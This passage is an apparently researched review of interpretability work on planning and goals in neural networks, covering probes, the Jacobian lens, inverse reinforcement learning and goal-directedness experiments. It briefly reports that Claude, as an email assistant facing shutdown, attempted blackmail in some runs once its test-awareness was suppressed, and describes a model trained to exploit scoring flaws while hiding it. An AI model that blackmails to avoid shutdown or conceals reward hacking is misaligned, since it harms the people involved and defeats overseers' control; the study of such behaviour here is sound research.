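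They first built a task that practically requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a 0 or a 1. The correct output is *x* if it receives a 0, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions if it receives a 1. A network can solve this by computing one sine at every position in its first layer and adding ten of them in its second. Without pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once.

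Only the normal networks solved the task. Their losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic networks' losses were between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Linear probes found the sine of ten times the current number in the first layer of the normal networks. The probes could not have computed this themselves, because it has almost no linear relationship to the number. The normal networks pre-cached even when a 1 appeared only 1% of the time, although about 90% of the sines are never needed at that rate.

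Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary text. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights on 64-token web passages.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Trained only for the next token, reading the earlier vectors of the normal model | 3.26 |

The myopia gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model typically gave the actual next token about 11% less probability than the normal model did. The gap between the normal model and one that sees only the current token is much larger, at 2.05, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs. The last row tests whether the normal model predicts the next token less accurately because it also prepares for later ones. A model that could use all its computation for the next token did only 0.02 better,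 so this loss is slight.

In a second set of models, Pythia, the gap between the normal and myopic versions grew with size, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest. They started these runs from published weights instead of training from scratch, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from their normal training, which would make the measured gap too small. The passages were again 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances. The trend agrees with the finding that the correct use of "a" and "an" improves with size, but these experiments don't show how much a model a hundred times larger pre-caches.

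Pre-caching is also a weaker property than planning. A network that stores the sine of a number for later use has computed an intermediate value without determining any output. To show that a model has determined a future output, researchers have to decode that output from the model's activations before the model produces it.

### Reading the next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a single activation vector contains enough information to predict the tokens after the next one. The vectors came from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. At some layers, the researchers could use one vector to reproduce the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy.

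The result showed that one vector can carry information about several coming tokens, but it is now mainly of historical interest because later work has made that less surprising. At the word "United" in a text about British history, "Kingdom of Great Britain" is easy to predict without any plan. Wu and colleagues showed that such information could be a by-product of predicting the next token. In Ma and Rui's experiments on ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

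### Predicting features of a whole answer

An exact word many tokens ahead may be the wrong thing to look for. A person who starts an explanation may have no particular words in mind but a fair idea of how long it will take. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six features of the coming answer:

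- its length in tokens,
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem,
- the animal that the model will introduce into a story,
- the option it will choose in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation,
- whether its answer to a hard question will be correct,
- whether its verdict on a factual claim will match the truth.

The probes were small neural networks trained on the answers the models gave when always picking the most probable token. They beat random guessing on the last four features, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. They still worked, though less well, on a different set of prompts for the same task. The probes did better on instruction-tuned models than on models without instruction tuning, and better on larger models within each family, up to 72 billion weights.

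The six features are not equally good evidence of planning. A model does not plan to answer a question wrongly, but a probe can predict the mistake because the question is hard. The activations may reflect that difficulty without containing anything about the answer. This would explain why Dong and colleagues could read the last two features from almost every layer, while length was clearest in the middle layers and the animal in the late ones. Length has a similar problem, because a question like "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites a long answer. A probe trained on the wording of the prompt would therefore be a better baseline than random guessing, which is too weak.

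The choice of animal in a story is a better test because the prompt leaves it open. After "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable", one model wrote "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". If the activations at the end of the prompt already indicated a parrot, the model had prepared it ten words ahead. That is about the length of a line of verse, although the task concerns a feature of the whole answer.

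Dong and colleagues also applied their probes while the model was writing. The probes predicted the animal and the correctness of an answer accurately at the start, less accurately in the middle, and more accurately again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local wording, then returns to the outline. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may just mean that the model stores the same information differently in the middle of a sentence.

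When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the models without instruction tuning did no better than chance, and most of the others did only slightly better. Probes of the models' activations were much more accurate, so a model's own estimate is a poor substitute for probing, at least for length.

The study did not change any activations, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences the answer.

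### Several moves in a stacking puzzle

Planning matters more in a puzzle, where the right first step depends on later ones. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used Blocksworld, in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a target one. The solver has to move the blocks on top of a stack before reaching the one at the bottom. Dong and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that language models consider several planning steps at once.

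Men and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B on a task easier than writing a plan from scratch. They trained the models further on planning, had them fill in blanks, and supplied the correct earlier text at each step, so a mistake in one move could not affect the next. The study is better evidence of what models of this size can learn than of what they do in ordinary use.

### Measuring shared information

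Probes bring a risk that the probe itself does part of the work. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training one to predict future output. Instead, they trained a separate network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, from which it had to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If *A* is the code for the activations of the prompt and *B* is the code for the last-layer vector from which the model predicts a later token, the *mutual information* between them is

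*I*(*A*; *B*) = sum over all pairs (*a*, *b*) of *p*(*a*, *b*) · log[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

If the two codes are independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*), so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. The sum grows as the first code narrows down the second more. It also depends on the number of codes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within one experiment. They do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

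Researchers trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued strings of symbols that follow the rules of an invented grammar. Mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. It fell just as rapidly in a larger model with 300 million weights.

In the second task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered nodes, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Here the information that the prompt's activations shared with the model's predictions did not fade with distance. On short paths, with two nodes between start and goal, the activations shared more information with the prediction of the second of these nodes than with that of the first. On long paths, with four nodes in between, the shared information stayed fairly high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues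 compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal.

The contrast between the tasks is clear, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the model. The code for the prompt summarises all its tokens in nearly every layer, including early ones where the activations are still close to the raw input, so it can reflect information available from the prompt alone. In the grammar, neighbouring symbols constrain each other more than distant ones, so the measure would fall with distance even if the model prepared nothing.

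The researchers also tested whether the model keeps track of alternatives. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, with no shared nodes. For puzzles that the model solved, they measured how much information the prompt's activations shared with the decoy and with the correct path that the model did not write. On short paths, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The model therefore distinguishes a second solution from a wrong path. As with Cruz's chess puzzles that have two good lines, this shows that the model has information about both options, but not that it compares them.

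All these figures come from models trained in the usual way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues repeated the experiments with *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once and so rewards preparation directly. This training raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85% but made no consistent difference to the measures of planning. This may be because the gradient through attention already rewards preparation wherever a task needs it.

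### Planned words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The evidence from commercial models grew in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Its *Jacobian lens* uses gradients between positions to read activations. The researchers measured how a small change in the vector at one position would change the final-layer vectors there and at every later position, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

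*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The method needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

Planned words appear in these lists. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the list at the start of the next line included "fight", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

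This experiment confirms, in a newer model and with a different method, that Claude can store a rhyme before writing the line. It is weaker evidence of backward planning than the Claude 3.5 Haiku couplets, because the only reported change before the rhyme is the adjective next to it, and "morning light" is a stock phrase. Claude could do this kind of preparation one word before the end of the line, as Qwen-3 mostly seems to. The paper describes the experiment for a single couplet.

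The lists also contain something like the features that Dong and colleagues predicted. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, words such as "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared while the model was still reading the user's sentence. Before instruction tuning, the model's list at that point had words such as "pain". The model seems to prepare the gist of its reply early, though "unsafe" may equally be a judgement of the message, made before the model has decided what to say.

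A word can appear on the list without the model acting on it. In one safety test, the model plays an email assistant that faces shutdown and discovers compromising information about an executive. The list just before its reply contained "leverage" and "threatening", but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs over six versions of the test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflect its suspicion that the situation is a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

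Predicting ordinary text seems to depend little on these representations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, most next-token predictions on ordinary documents stayed the same, but the model became much worse at sonnets, summaries and multi-step reasoning. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working. A model that can write down its intermediate steps has less need to hold them in its activations, so part of the plan for a long answer may be in the text.

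### The horizons compared

| Evidence | What researchers read | How far ahead | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | The tokens after the next one | A few tokens | Set phrases are easy to predict |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, grammar | Information shared with later predictions | Mostly within ten tokens | The prompt alone may explain it |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, paths | Later nodes and an unused solution | Up to four nodes | Small models trained only for this task |
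| Rhyme experiments, including Claude | A rhyme sound or word | One line, six to eight words | The verse form fixes the position |
| Dong and colleagues, animal | A word that the prompt leaves open | About ten words in the example | No test of whether the model uses it |
| Dong and colleagues, length and steps | A rough property of the output | The whole answer | The wording of the prompt gives much of it away |

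Researchers find coarser information the further ahead they look, and weaker evidence that the model uses it. In the rhyme experiments, researchers changed a stored sound or word and the model wrote a different line. For a whole answer, probes recover only summary features, such as its length, and nobody has shown that changing the decoded length makes the model write an answer of the new length.

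None of these studies has decoded a model's plan for a whole answer, such as the order of the points in an essay or the structure of a long program, before the model writes it. Dong and colleagues cite work that hints at look-ahead beyond a single sentence, suggesting that the tokens where a text changes topic may encode information about the next paragraph. The Jacobian lens would not reveal an outline even if the model had one, because it gives a ranked list of single words without showing how they relate.

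None of these studies has decoded an aim that persists across conversations. A model computes new activations in each conversation, so a lasting aim has to be stored in the weights or in notes the model can reread, and it has to produce similar activations every time.

The closest result comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The Jacobian lens decoded "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training. The paper interprets this as a standing representation of the hidden objective. That may be right, but the researchers did not test whether removing the two words changes the model's replies.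 They also already knew the hidden objective, and "reward" and "bias" would be hard to interpret without that knowledge.

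## Why can one plan serve many different goals?

Even if researchers decoded every step of a plan correctly, they might not know its goal. A woman who drives over a bridge to a pharmacy would take the same bridge to visit the church next to it. Reinforcement learning makes this problem precise by representing a goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each thing an agent can do or reach. Researchers can then ask which reward functions would make a given plan the best one.

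### The key and the exit

An agent stands in a maze. A key lies 3 steps away, and the agent picks it up by stepping on it. An exit lies further along the same path, 8 steps from the start, behind a locked door that only the key opens. The *key agent* gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the key, and the *exit agent* gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, *γ*, here 0.9. Each agent receives its reward on the step after it arrives, so a place *t* steps away is worth 0.9^*t* at the start:

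- key agent: 0.9^3 = 0.73
- exit agent: 0.9^8 = 0.43

One agent wants the key as a terminal goal and the other wants it as an instrumental goal, but their first three steps are identical. A perfect probe that read their plans three steps ahead would therefore return the same plan for both. Any agent that wanted something behind the door would also fetch the key.

Behaviour that would follow from most goals is poor evidence about any of them. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* illustrates this with a house where someone has been living. An intact vase suggests that the person cares about it, because under most reward functions it would have been broken. Dust on the vase is only weak evidence of what the person wants, since dust settles without any effort on their part.

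### Working backwards from actions to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the best one. Let *V*(*s*) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it follows the policy. In the simplest case, where the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal if, in every state,

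average *V*(next state) after the chosen action ≥ average *V*(next state) after any other action

A set of inequalities narrows down the possible rewards but doesn't determine a single one. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because then no action is better than any other. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another awkward solution, which rewards whatever the agent does in each state and gives nothing for any other action. Under that reward, the exit agent's only goal would be to walk the path it walks.

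Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy look best compared with the alternatives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says later algorithms also add some structure or criterion to choose among reward functions. These rules help build a robot that copies an expert, but they are not evidence that the expert has the selected goal.

Cao and colleagues calculated how much remains open. They considered agents that also get a small reward for keeping their choices random, and so give every action some probability. For any such policy and any function *v* that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

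reward(*s*, *a*) = *λ* ln *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × average *v*(next state)

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and *λ* is the weight on randomness. A maze with 100 squares and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each square must add to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of the squares, which the policy gives no information about.

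### Rewards that change without changing behaviour

Part of this freedom has a simple form. Suppose we attach an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called a *potential*, to each state and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

*R*′ = *R* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this *shaping* never changes which policies are optimal, because the added terms cancel along any route. Each step adds *γ* times the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. This leaves only −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from that start, so the routes keep their ranking.

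Let Φ be 0.5 while the exit agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the game ends.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, reaches the key | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 to 8, walks to the exit | 0 | −0.05 each |
| 9, leaves | 1 | 0.50 |
| Discounted total | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The shaped agent gets almost as much reward for the key as for the exit, yet it behaves exactly like the original. It later loses the 0.45 through small deductions along the way and a final one when it leaves. If someone unlocked the door and moved the key off the path, neither agent would fetch the key.

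A bonus can change an agent's goal if no later penalty cancels it. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a destination but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based rewards are the only added rewards guaranteed not to change the goal when nothing else is known about the environment.

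Shaping also lowers the value an agent assigns to each state by Φ. The exit agent values standing at the key at 0.9^5, or 0.59, while the shaped agent values it at 0.09. Researchers who decoded those two numbers might conclude that the agents had different goals, although ideal agents of the two kinds would act the same in every maze. The rewards are not equivalent for an agent with limited look-ahead. An agent that looked only three steps ahead would see the bonus for the key but not the later repayments.

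The ambiguity between the key agent and the exit agent matters for safety because they agree only on the first three steps. The exit agent and its shaped twin agree in every maze, so it makes no practical difference which of them we have. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

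### What a rejected line adds

A decoded plan can distinguish these two agents before they move if it reaches far enough. The key agent has nothing to gain after the third step, so we would not expect it to have an eight-step plan that ends at the exit. Decoding further ahead therefore rules out more goals.

A network may also represent lines that it evaluates but does not choose. Suppose the maze has an unlocked exit 5 steps away in the opposite direction, and a second key that would delay leaving. Let *k* be the agent's reward for each key and *e* its reward for reaching an exit, which ends the game.

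| Line | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Chosen: key at step 3, exit at step 8 | 0.73*k* + 0.43*e* |
| Rejected: unlocked exit at step 5 | 0.59*e* |
| Rejected: key at step 3, second key at step 7, exit at step 12 | 0.73*k* + 0.48*k* + 0.28*e* |

If the agent chose the best line, the first line must be worth at least as much as each of the others. Preferring it to the unlocked exit implies that *k* is at least 0.22*e*, and preferring it to the longer tour implies that *k* is at most 0.31*e*. Together, these bounds rule out both the key agent and the exit agent, and leave an agent that values a key at 22% to 31% of an exit.

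An observer could derive the same inequalities from the agent's walk alone, but only by assuming that the agent knew about both alternatives. An exit agent that had never noticed the unlocked exit would also walk towards the key. Decoding the rejected line gives evidence that the agent knew about that alternative.

Skalse and colleagues modelled a judge who compares two lines and errs more often when their values are close, so the error rate shows how strongly the judge prefers one to the other. Unlimited comparisons of whole lines from the start determine the reward except for shaping and changes to steps that no line reaches. If the judge also compares partial lines, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. An internal score for partial lines would therefore be much more informative than a record of chosen moves, provided that the network chose its moves by that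 score.

An inequality holds only if the system rejected the line because of what the line leads to. The Sokoban agent dropped a 7-square route in favour of a 13-square one because the network finished constructing the longer route first. If we treated that choice as a preference, we would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers longer routes. In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network drops a winning line for a losing move, and the same reasoning would wrongly imply that it prefers to lose.

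The decoded plan's limited horizon also restricts what we can infer about the agent's goals. The value of a line includes everything the agent expects after the last decoded step, so the exit may be a means to something outside the maze. The bounds on *k* and *e* also assume that the agent could value only keys and exits. They no longer hold if it might also value something else, such as the colour of the corridor.

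Comparisons also don't constrain outcomes that cannot occur in the situations studied. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of data, a reward learned in one environment can be essentially arbitrary in another environment wherever actions have different effects there. The result is this strong because the reward can depend on where a step ends, as well as on where it starts and which action the agent takes.

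### An objective inside the network

If a network's behaviour and plans don't determine its goal, researchers could look for a part of the network that represents the goal itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learned network that fits this definition is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Because a mesa-optimiser represents its objective internally, interpretability researchers could in principle find that objective.

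Of the systems examined so far, the Sokoban agent, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, comes closest. But the only thing in it resembling a score is the strength of activation along a route, which does not rank successful routes by what they achieve. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the filters that start routes at boxes and targets. Nothing else in the network seems to represent that aim in a form one could read or replace. In the maze agent, researchers have found a marked destination but no search over routes.

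John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a way to align an AI, which he hopes will work because its goal is separable from its search process. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find its general search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth says the proposal assumes that such a search process exists and that networks learn concepts close enough to human ones.

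Several experiments look like small versions of this retargeting. Researchers moved the maze agent's target with one activation and changed Claude's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "green", and in both cases the rest of the system competently produced new behaviour. But Wentworth's exchange with a commenter shows why these results are not yet enough. A capable search calls itself repeatedly on smaller problems, and Wentworth wants to retarget only the "outermost call", which sets the overall aim. Changing the rhyme to "green" replaced the target of an inner call. Claude still wrote a couplet because the user had asked for one, and the edit did not change that aim or any further goal it served.

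The same commenter also objects that a search relies on shortcuts specific to its goal, so researchers would have to change those shortcuts along with the target. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide wherever the destination is. The small networks contain both kinds of shortcut. The Sokoban filters that extend a route along free squares would work for a target anywhere, and Leela's rook heads would work for any chess goal, but Leela's late preference for safe moves is useful only for winning.

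### Many drives instead of one goal

According to shard theory, an agent need not have a single objective. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review, traces the theory to a 2022 post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner and retells their example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it and to keep track of where it might be, because each of these has led to juice. The theory describes human values as collections of such learned responses, which particular situations activate. The review adds that the same might apply to AI systems that learn by reinforcement.

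The theory suggests a third kind of maze agent, one that has often picked up a key on the way to an exit and may come to seek keys even where no door is locked, as the Heist agent did. Mini and colleagues' mouse also fits the theory. Subtracting the cheese vector left its tendency to go to the corner in place, as one would expect if the two drives are partly separate.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has many drives or one goal. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward function. This holds even for a mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner, though its reward function might be an ugly list of exceptions. The difference has to lie in how the network is organised, and a short list of drives may be the better description for predicting behaviour in new mazes. Brown and Young's agents fit the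 single-goal description better, since one score per object predicted most of their choices.

Shard theory is harder to apply to a chess network, because training rewarded the same kind of result in every game. Yet the network's individual moves can look like a contest between drives. In the mate that BT4 missed, features for defence outweighed the winning capture, and removing an irrelevant pawn reversed the outcome.

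### Intentions as a separate thing

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention settles what a person will do, whereas even a strong desire can lose to another desire. Someone who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it, rules out options that conflict with it and works out the means. Once the woman intends to cross the bridge, she stops comparing it with the ring road and starts thinking about which lane to take.

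If this is right, a decoded plan may be complete evidence of an intention without revealing the desire behind it. Bratman's criteria also distinguish the systems better than the word "plan" does. The winning line in a forgotten chess puzzle influences the output but doesn't determine it, so it behaves more like one of several competing desires. The maze mouse has no memory and recomputes its destination at every step, so if the destination persists, it does so because the picture hardly changes between steps.

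The Sokoban agent has a memory, and it sometimes kept its old route after researchers opened a shorter one, which resembles an intention that resists reconsideration. Claude's "rabbit" has two other features of an intention, since it influenced the words before it and the line ended with it. But a couplet gives the model little reason to change its plan, so the experiment did not test whether the plan would resist reconsideration.

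### Where a chess network could keep its goal

In the standard example from the Leela studies, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can deliver checkmate on h4. A player who wants to win would choose this line, and so would one who only wants the game to end quickly or one who enjoys sacrifices. Looking further ahead would not distinguish these players, because checkmate ends the game. They differ in how they would rank other endings, such as a slow win against a quick draw. A terminal goal would therefore have to be part of the network's evaluation of outcomes.

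When Leela runs with search, it uses a separate part of the network, the value head, to predict who will win. This prediction serves as a goal only because the search picks the moves that raise it for the player to move. If a programmer reversed that preference for Leela's own moves, the same value head would guide it towards defeat.

Replacing a system's goal would still leave parts that were built for the old one. Another commenter on Wentworth's post considers retargeting the chess program Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible. The search would still run, but the heuristics that speed it up and the tables of solved endgames are designed for winning. Leela has the same problem because its policy head guides the search's early visits. With a new value head and the old policy head, Leela would pursue the new goal but use many of its visits on moves that are good for the old one.

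Researchers decoded the look-ahead in the network running without search, where the goal is much harder to locate. The value head plays no part in choosing the move there. If anything in the single forward pass evaluates how the line ends, it must be in the layers that the value and policy heads share, and none of the studies has found it.

Reading the value head could still help. The policy gives no information about the values, but the two together would determine the reward in the setting that Cao and colleagues studied. That setting has a single agent and no opponent, and the values must be the ones the agent actually acts on. The CoinRun critic, like the value head, was trained to estimate future reward, and it was misleading about what the agent was trying to reach.

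## Which experiments can separate a final goal from a step towards it?

If someone unlocked the door and moved the key into a side corridor, the exit agent would walk straight to the exit, while the key agent would turn off to fetch the key. Experiments that separate a goal from a means create situations like this, in which the two call for different actions. How much such an experiment proves depends on what the observer already knows about the agent.

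### Letting the observer design the maze

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a method in which an observer chooses a series of environments and watches the same agent act in each, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from behaviour in one fixed environment. Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity about the agent's rewards. *Representational* ambiguity remains after any experiment, because changes such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never affect what the agent does. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when different rewards would have led to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far, and better experiments can remove it.

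In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations fit the first maze equally well. When the observer rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that *y* is rewarding too. A further maze shows that the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

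An observer who can set any rules of movement needs surprisingly few environments:

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other square. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding square. The same procedure finds the least rewarding one.
2. On every other square *s*, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability *α* and to the best with probability 1 − *α*. The agent prefers the gamble if *α* · *R*(worst) + (1 − *α*) · *R*(best) > *R*(*s*).
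3. Change *α*, halving the remaining range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. This gives *R*(*s*) as a point on the scale from worst to best.

On a grid of 100 squares, finding the best square takes 7 environments and finding the worst takes another 7. A further 7 place all the remaining squares on the scale from worst to best, to within 1% of its length, so 21 environments are enough.

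Real experimenters can seldom change the rules so freely. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an observer who could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With the best single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen by a program to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27. With random mazes, it was 0.97 at best. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes randomly varied environments as a potentially very wasteful way to infer a reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to find a reward that carries over to new ones.

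These results show that a single plan is often ambiguous because too few experiments have been run. But the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, understands every new maze and has one fixed reward that depends only on the square it reaches. The last assumption excludes reward shaping, because a shaped reward also depends on the square the agent leaves. The other two matter more in practice. If a new maze confuses the agent, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour will mistake the confusion for a preference.

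### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reverse the problem by assuming an observer who knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not its *world model*, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They ask when the observer can use the agent's past behaviour to predict its decision in a new setting. In the basic case, the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the setting where it was trained.

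Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, treatment 0 succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment 1 in 60%. Hospitals then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the training data but make different predictions for the new patients. In the first model, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of them and treatment 0 in 20%, while in the second, treatment 0 succeeds in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%. An observer cannot know which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

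The observer can sometimes rule out a decision all the same. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could see in treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

*P*₁(that blood pressure, success) + *P*₀(that blood pressure, failure) − 1

Here *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the shares of training patients under each treatment who had the blood pressure in question and the stated outcome. The formula counts every patient with a different blood pressure as if treatment 1 would fail and treatment 0 would succeed. The numbers above give 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI may well prefer treatment 0. Shares of 0.8 and 0.6 would give +0.4, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction therefore works best when the new situation was common in training.

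Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, in line with Amin and Singh's approach. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no behaviour in training can rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal also weakens the prediction. Suppose the AI pursues a *proxy*, its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes. The −0.4 then becomes −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measurements, the value becomes −1, the lowest possible, and behaviour in training gives no information.

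In the maze, for example, an agent that fetches a key after someone has removed the door may value the key itself, or may believe there is another door. To tell which, experimenters have to control what the agent believes. This is easier with a language model than with a mouse in a maze, because experimenters can explain the rules to it.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid with a symbol for each wall, open square and object, and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time, after some written reasoning. The prompt explained that the agent picks up a key by stepping on it and needs the key to open a locked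 door.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key.

The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that fetching the key is mostly a means to reaching the goal. The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The prompt may also have contributed, because it stressed the need to pick up the key before opening a door and included an example grid with a door. Although 75% of the non-optimal moves were detours towards the key, only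 about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so these detours made up about 2% of all moves.

In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly more often on otherwise identical grids without the key (75.5% against 71.4%). The key evidently changed the model's behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same route without the key. If it already favoured that route, the key attracted it less than one would infer from the 67.3% figure.

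The experiment doesn't measure how much the model would give up for the key. An agent that values a key for its own sake should accept a detour up to some length, and that limit should be fairly consistent across grids. We have no reason to expect a consistent limit from an agent that only has a habit of moving towards keys. Amin and Singh's method of varying the distances would distinguish the two.

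### What the model's activations contain

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, and again at the last three tokens of the reasoning. One probe received these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time when it was a small neural network, but only 39.1% of the time when it was linear. The probes tended to mark several squares around the true position of the goal, but even on 15 × 15 grids their best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

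To decode plans, the researchers trained a probe to predict the next ten moves all at once. If the probe had predicted them one after another, it could have continued a route by itself, for example by repeating the previous direction.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
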